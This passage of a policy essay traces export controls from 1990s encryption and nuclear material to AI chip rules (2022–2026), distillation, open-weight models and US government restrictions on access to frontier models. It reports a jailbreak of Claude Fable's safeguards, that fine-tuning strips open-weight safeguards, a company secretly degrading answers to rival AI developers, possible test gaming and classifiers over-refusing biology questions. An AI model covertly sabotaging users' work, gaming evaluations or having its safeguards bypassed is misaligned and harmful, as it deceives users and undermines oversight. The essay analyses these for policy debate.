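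Commercial pressure probably mattered more. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, software companies were losing foreign customers, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The government had already raised the limit on key length to 56 bits, first for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In September 1999 it decided to drop the limit, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export mass-market products of any strength to most of the world after one technical review, and programmers could post open source code online if they notified the government.

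Public evidence cannot establish whether the controls were worth it, because the NSA does not publish what they allowed it to read. They almost certainly prolonged the use of weak encryption on the early web. Programmers had built 40-bit and other export-grade modes into common software, and left them there after they stopped serving a legal purpose in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force connections to about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites back into one of these modes and break their encryption.

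### Uranium, machine tools and files

The American government tried to control bomb material and encryption for similar reasons, but it had far more success with bomb material, partly because nobody can copy uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of it in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Even with a perfect process, extracting that much would take three and a half tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb. Encryption software can be copied for free, and every copy works as well as the original.

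Controls on things that can be copied also need more effective enforcement. Suppose officials stop 90 per cent of attempts to get round a control. A weapons programme that needs three controlled machines, and tries once for each, has a one in a thousand chance of getting them all (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If twenty people each try once to send a program abroad, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one copy gets out (1 − 0.9^20), and then everyone can have it. Both figures are too low, because smugglers and programmers can try again after a failure.

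The machine tools that CoCom restricted fall between uranium and encryption software. The Soviet shipyard could not copy a milling machine as it could a program, and it needed the right controls and trained operators to run one. But each machine it obtained kept producing propellers, whereas a smuggled kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb.

Nuclear facilities are also easier to find than software. A reactor gives off heat, and handling uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab. An encryption program can be kept on a disk in a drawer, and officials who find one copy still don't know how many others exist.

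Even in the nuclear case, knowledge leaked, though most of the fissile material did not. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the hardest step in building a bomb. One way is to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home. The technology later spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

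One of those three physicists, Kemp, has since argued that the material is no longer easy to deny people either. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled imports. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had done so with modest staff and equipment, and access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* adds that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

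A country that can build a basic centrifuge is still a long way from a bomb, since it needs thousands of them working together and has to hide the plant or accept the consequences of discovery. Export controls can add years to that work and give other governments time to notice. But if Kemp is right, most countries without a bomb could have built one by now and have held back because of alliances, fear of punishment or a lack of interest. He concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons a country might want a bomb.

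## Export controls on AI chips and the spread of models, 2022 to 2026

An advanced AI chip is much harder to make than a basic centrifuge. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips. At most stages of production, only a few companies can do the work, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it. In October 2022 the American government began using that position to keep the best chips from China.

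### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers buy to train AI models, and AMD is its main competitor. Both rely on design software from companies such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs, and only Samsung and Intel have plants that are nearly as advanced. Each chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The factories depend on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

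The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make some chips for Chinese customers. The embargo also depends on other governments, as CoCom did. Washington has less control over ASML, so it needed help from the Dutch government, which has never let the company's most advanced machines go to China.

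### Speed limits for chips

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip if it passed two limits. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its computing score had to reach 4,800. Later rules call this score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992. Officials gave mainly military reasons for the rule, saying China could use such chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to plan military operations faster. They also mentioned surveillance. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim in a speech, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

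Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had closed the gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange limit, so slower exchange no longer exempted a chip. The rule also counted computing power per square millimetre, so that sellers could not replace one large chip with several small ones.

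Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100, which made it poor for training models, but its memory is faster. It was good for running models because a chip doing that spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted China's own chip industry by limiting exports of fast memory and more kinds of factory equipment. Officials wanted to slow China's production of chips for weapons and AI. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more carefully.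 TSMC had been making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and in 2024 analysts found a matching chip inside a Huawei AI processor.

### The rule that nobody enforced

Until January 2025 the controls mostly concerned China and countries that might pass chips on to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have covered the whole world. It would have let eighteen close partners buy chips fairly freely and capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each until 2027, with extra allowances for approved data centres. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials said they wanted AI to spread through a secure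 and trusted system, and to keep dangerous models from hostile users.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, saying the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, but allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, now gave a commercial reason for selling, arguing that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology.

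The next change concerned the H200, a much stronger chip. Under a rule dated 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), officials stopped presuming they would refuse export licences for China and began deciding case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The stated reason was to maintain American "technological superiority". The table shows how the policy treats four Nvidia chips.

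| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | no sales from April 2025, sales again from July 2025 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | no sales from October 2022, case by case from January 2026 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case by case from January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of refusal |

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could still rent thousands in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's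 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for that computing power is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training took 2.79 million H800-hours. Since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H800, 760 H200s could do the same work in roughly five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of late-2024 size, but today's largest training runs would take it years.

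The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might stay below it by renting smaller blocks of chips at several unconnected sites. This would work better for running a model than for training one, because developers can split users' questions between sites, while chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule formally cancels the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, but the Commerce Department had shown in June 2026 that it could still restrict particular models by letter.

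Officials appear to have disagreed about these controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, from three unnamed people, that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The bureau's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Another rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, remains on hold until 10 January 2027 under the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

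### Military advantage, safety or profit?

The 2022 and 2023 rules reached beyond their military aim, keeping chips from every Chinese company, including those that only wanted to build chatbots. Officials had some reason for this, since they can't easily see who uses a Chinese data centre once the chips are sold. But such broad rules fit Sullivan's aim of a large general lead at least as well as they fit the military one.

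The H200 policy mainly protects American supply. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and each can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. Buyers must screen out prohibited users, but the military aim is hard to see in some approvals. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) revealed that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

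The November rule better fits its stated purpose of keeping Chinese companies from training models that could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, on the grounds that they are less of a threat.

None of these rules is mainly a safety restriction. The diffusion rule's control on model weights came closest, because anybody who stole a dangerous model could misuse it. The chip rules might delay a dangerous Chinese model, but they place no conditions on what American companies train. The lead Sullivan wanted could still make people safer if those ahead used the time to take precautions, but the rules do not require them to.

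### How many chips reached China

According to the committee's records, companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that BIS approved 75,000 of the 948,950 chips intended for Alibaba and its affiliates. It approved all 150,000 intended for Tencent. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

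By then Beijing was the main obstacle. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it admitted H200s only under its own import licences and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong was a convenient place to leave the chips because it is outside the mainland but counts as China under American export rules.

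Nvidia said that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $25,000, which is a guess, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. The report of 600,000 can be right only if Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or had not yet counted them as sales.

Smuggling may have brought more AI chips into China than legal trade did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate is second-hand and has no published method, so it could be far off. Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of AI chips. Some of those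 chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

China's own output is just as uncertain. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The first figure is a rival government's forecast and the second is a company's plan. A 910C is about 80 per cent as fast as an H200 at 16-bit calculation, so the planned output would be equivalent to roughly 470,000 H200s. If both reports are right, Beijing was leaving more computing power in Hong Kong than Huawei hoped to add with its main chip in a year.

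### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so estimates of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag overlap. The research group Epoch AI has published several estimates:

| Date | Models compared | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best open and closed models | time for an open model to match a closed one on each benchmark | 5 to 22 months |
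| October 2025 | best open and closed models | time to match on an index that merges many benchmarks | about 3 months on average |
| January 2026 | best Chinese and American models | time to match on the same index since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

The last two figures look inconsistent because the Chinese average includes 2023, when Chinese developers were probably furthest behind. None of the three figures covers the models of late 2026. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15 per cent, but converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind.

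Benchmarks probably make the lag look too small. Developers can tune a model to score well on well-known tests, and American companies have stronger models they have not released. But a model six months behind may be good enough for most military or commercial uses.

### Distillation

Chip controls do nothing to stop capabilities from leaking through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing the stronger model's weights.

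In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Companies do often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, but breaking their terms is not necessarily a crime.

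An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Sixteen million exchanges contain little text compared with what a model is initially trained on. If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But a model that already has the basics can learn a lot from good examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, greatly improved the reasoning of smaller models that other companies had built.

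Distillation could therefore explain much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but it can't explain how Chinese developers trained the underlying models so cheaply. The second view in the Reuters report fits this evidence better. A good test would be whether the lag grew after American companies blocked the accounts, though new chips and methods would also affect the lag.

### After the weights are public

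Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some American officials wanted to retaliate with export controls on Chinese open models. According to Lawfare, the treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table", and more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad limits.

Controls on a published model can do little about the copies already made, a problem the US government also had with encryption software in the 1990s. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can bypass the model's built-in safeguards by training it a little further. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either* explains that anyone with a copy can also build it into a weapon or a surveillance system without the developer's knowledge.

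Partly for this reason, the diffusion rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The exemption also allowed a developer to avoid the control on its weights by publishing them.

Large models need far more hardware than encryption software did. V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the whole model. Its combined TPP is about 127,000, or 1 per cent of the November threshold. Chip controls are unlikely to stop a determined group from getting one server. Serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents takes far more servers, and governments can still limit access to that many.

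*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The best time to act is before release, when a government can still limit access to training chips, require tests of the model, or make the developer protect the weights from theft. After release, it can regulate the companies that host the model, which are easier to find than people with private copies. Limits on American releases alone could backfire. An article in Just Security argues that universities and small companies around the world would switch to Chinese models.

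### Did the controls buy time?

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Requests for 3.4 million chips, heavy smuggling and the rental of foreign data centres suggest that Chinese chips did not meet demand. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in the weeks after the November rule, though it is too early to tell how much will come back.

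A rough calculation shows how much time this could be worth. If leading developers multiply their training compute by *g* each year, and one country has *R* times as much as another, the second country is behind by

lag in years = log *R* ÷ log *g*

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing at least fourfold a year. In 2025 it found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters that it could identify, and China about 15 per cent, a fivefold gap. At fourfold annual growth, computing power takes 14 months to grow fivefold, so China would lag by 14 months, about twice the average lag that Epoch measured. Distillation, better methods or hidden chips may account for the difference. By the same calculation, if the controls halved China's computing power, they added six months to its lag.

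Six months is useful only to a government that uses the time. The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He had an interest in getting the rules changed, but Huawei undoubtedly gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. Parliament had little success when it tried to stop British craftsmen from taking this kind of knowledge abroad.

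Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that friendly countries, not only China, may build alternatives if American rules look protectionist or unpredictable. These countries had some reason for concern, since Washington dropped a worldwide licensing system within four months and an H20 ban after three.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its refusal to admit most of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell shows that it will protect its own chipmakers even when it could buy American chips. The controls probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway, while leaving its developers short of computing power in the meantime. This tradeoff looks good for the United States if the most important advances in AI come before Chinese factories catch up, and much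 worse if they come in the 2030s.

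## Who may use the strongest AI models, 2019 to 2026

Chip controls affect who can train a strong model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model, and can cut a customer off within minutes. Until 2026, developers made nearly all decisions about access themselves.

An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. At first OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Its policy director, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, said OpenAI was "trying to get ahead of this", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI called the plan a "staged release" and shared larger versions with selected partners. In August two graduate students trained and published a model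 the same size as the largest version, so the restriction had kept such a model from the public for about six months. OpenAI released its own in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a stronger reason to hold back a model in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use the same skill to break into hospitals, banks or power companies.

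Anthropic therefore limited the model's release to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before anyone could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

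The safety case for Glasswing is that it gives defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Attackers could no longer use any flaw fixed by then. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most of these, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The software developer Simon Willison also thought the industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026).

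Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best tools, but it had chosen only about 200 to use Mythos. Its choices also had commercial effects, because two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products in competition with companies that could not use the model. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

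### The order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the rejection to reported objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and calls the final order a scaled-back version.

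The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone design a biological virus would not qualify a model.

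Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on this process authorises mandatory licensing. The public might have to wait much longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners get access first.

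RUSI objects that officials get access to a model first, under criteria that outsiders cannot see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. Secrecy has one advantage, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that developers might game benchmarks to get around regulation.

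### A limit that users could not see

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as suspected attempts at distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

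The model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks, described another limit that Anthropic would not show to users. If someone asked for help building a frontier language model, such as designing its training infrastructure or chips, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse. It could do this by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its training. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mistakenly describes the hidden limit as one on distillation.

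The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic's own researchers kept access to the full model. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports criticism of this arrangement. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that the leading company would keep advancing the frontier with its best model while sabotaging everyone else, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

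Anthropic can't justify giving a researcher deliberately bad answers without warning, even if slowing rivals could make people safer because its precautions were better than theirs. It apologised the next day and made the limit visible. By 11 June, Fable was passing these requests to an Opus model. The limit remained, so Anthropic still had a stronger tool for building AI than the one it sold to its competitors. London's Stationers were in a similar position when they searched other printers' shops for illegal books.

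Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist, thinks the deeper problem is that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he fears a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can do leading research only if a few private companies allow it. He proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. Its researchers would probably still need those companies' permission to use the strongest models, but they would be more independent than most university scientists are now.

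### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government soon restricted who could use Anthropic's models. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about this. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

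The restriction also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a *deemed export*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
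|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | no customers | no customers |
| 26 June | no customers | over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | the public | American organisations first, with others awaiting approval |

Lutnick cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the evidence was that Amazon's method had got Fable to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen Amazon's research thought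 it was not aimed at offence.

Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it had a reason to play down the danger. But Amazon and the government had the report and could have run the same tests on the other models, so a false claim would have been risky. If the claim is right, shutting Fable down kept very little from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. The government may have worried that a worse bypass would follow, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find one eventually.

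Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told The Information that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model that officials knew was jailbroken, meaning someone had got round its safeguards, and that the export controls followed within two hours (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If these accounts are right, officials tried to persuade Anthropic before they imposed the controls.

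The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year because the company would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his main complaint is that the government had no trusted procedure for checking Amazon's findings or choosing a proportionate response. He proposes a security review agency, set up by law, with limited emergency powers.

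The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. The executive order's promise about licensing applied only to its own section, while Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review blog article that questions whether access to a hosted model is an export, since the software never leaves its American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

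The American government had never controlled encryption software this effectively, because copies of PGP were on disks around the world. Anthropic held Fable's weights itself and could cut off every customer with one decision.

### The price of getting it back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable also refused basic biology questions. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls stated that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

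Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, to share intelligence about threats before publishing it, and to provide staff and computing power for government research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Much of this resembled the executive order's voluntary framework, and the company had already been doing joint testing with the government for nearly two years. But it made these promises after losing its best products for 18 days and while still under threat of another shutdown, so it could not easily have refused.

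In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and set out in law, but it objected to how officials had used their power in this case. A law setting out that process would also protect Anthropic's business, because the company would know in advance what could get a model withdrawn.

### Users in other countries

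The British government's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, but British customers, like all others, lost access to the model three days after its release. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the shutdown showed that a foreign government can withdraw a leading model "on a whim", with no way for users to appeal.

Lowy doubts that most countries can realistically build their own frontier models. It wants Australia to use its minerals and renewable energy, which chipmakers and data centres need, to win influence over AI, and to work with other countries on a global treaty to share the gains. This leverage would be slow, because an American company would probably have months to find other suppliers, while Australian users of Fable had no warning.

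Some governments are trying to build their own models. RUSI describes a British group, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European programme to support home-grown AI. Latin American and South-East Asian groups are developing regional models, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An open-weight model may be weaker than Fable, but once a government has a copy, nobody can switch it off. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, though a frontier model must be replaced far more often than a bomb.

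### Officials begin to choose the users

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company then released it in stages. Axios reported that Sacks publicly objected to limiting access to America's best models, because Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by supporting innovation. Some investors and executives wanted clear federal rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

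On 17 July CNBC reported that the government had to approve the lists of organisations that could use companies' strongest cybersecurity models. This applied to Anthropic's Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. The government's own programme was called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed this. Under the June order, companies and officials were to choose partners together, and the government had no veto.

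Safety is a reasonable argument for involving the government. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant has links to a hostile state or has already lost data to hackers, and a private company may not. Officials can also direct a model to places that need it but would bring a developer little business, such as the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities mentioned in the June order. But a power to approve users would also let officials reward friendly companies and punish critics. The reports do not show that anyone has used it this way.

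Michael made the threat to uncooperative developers explicit in October, the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force where he is a vice chair responsible for relations with AI companies. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep developers in line, he said yes, and cited past limits on encryption and on foreigners' access to technology. He also suspected that companies that ask for regulation may want the government to stop rivals from getting ahead.

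His suspicion is fair, but making companies cooperate is a different aim from keeping a dangerous model from foreigners, since an uncooperative company can have a harmless model. The encryption controls are also a poor precedent, because they gave officials so much discretion that an appeals court panel ruled against them in 1999.

### China's limits on its own models

China has restricted its own companies' models for longer and partly for openly political reasons. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. The measures exempt research institutes and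 companies that do not offer a service to the public.

Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5 per cent of test questions it ought to answer. The second limit shows that officials were worried about making the models useless. American developers face the same tradeoff when their classifiers block harmless biology questions.

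Some of the Chinese rules protect users from fraud, discrimination or the loss of private data. The political rules mainly protect the Chinese Communist Party, much as Soviet controls on copiers protected the Soviet party. China's political rules are easier to enforce on a public chatbot than on a model with open weights.

### Applying for access

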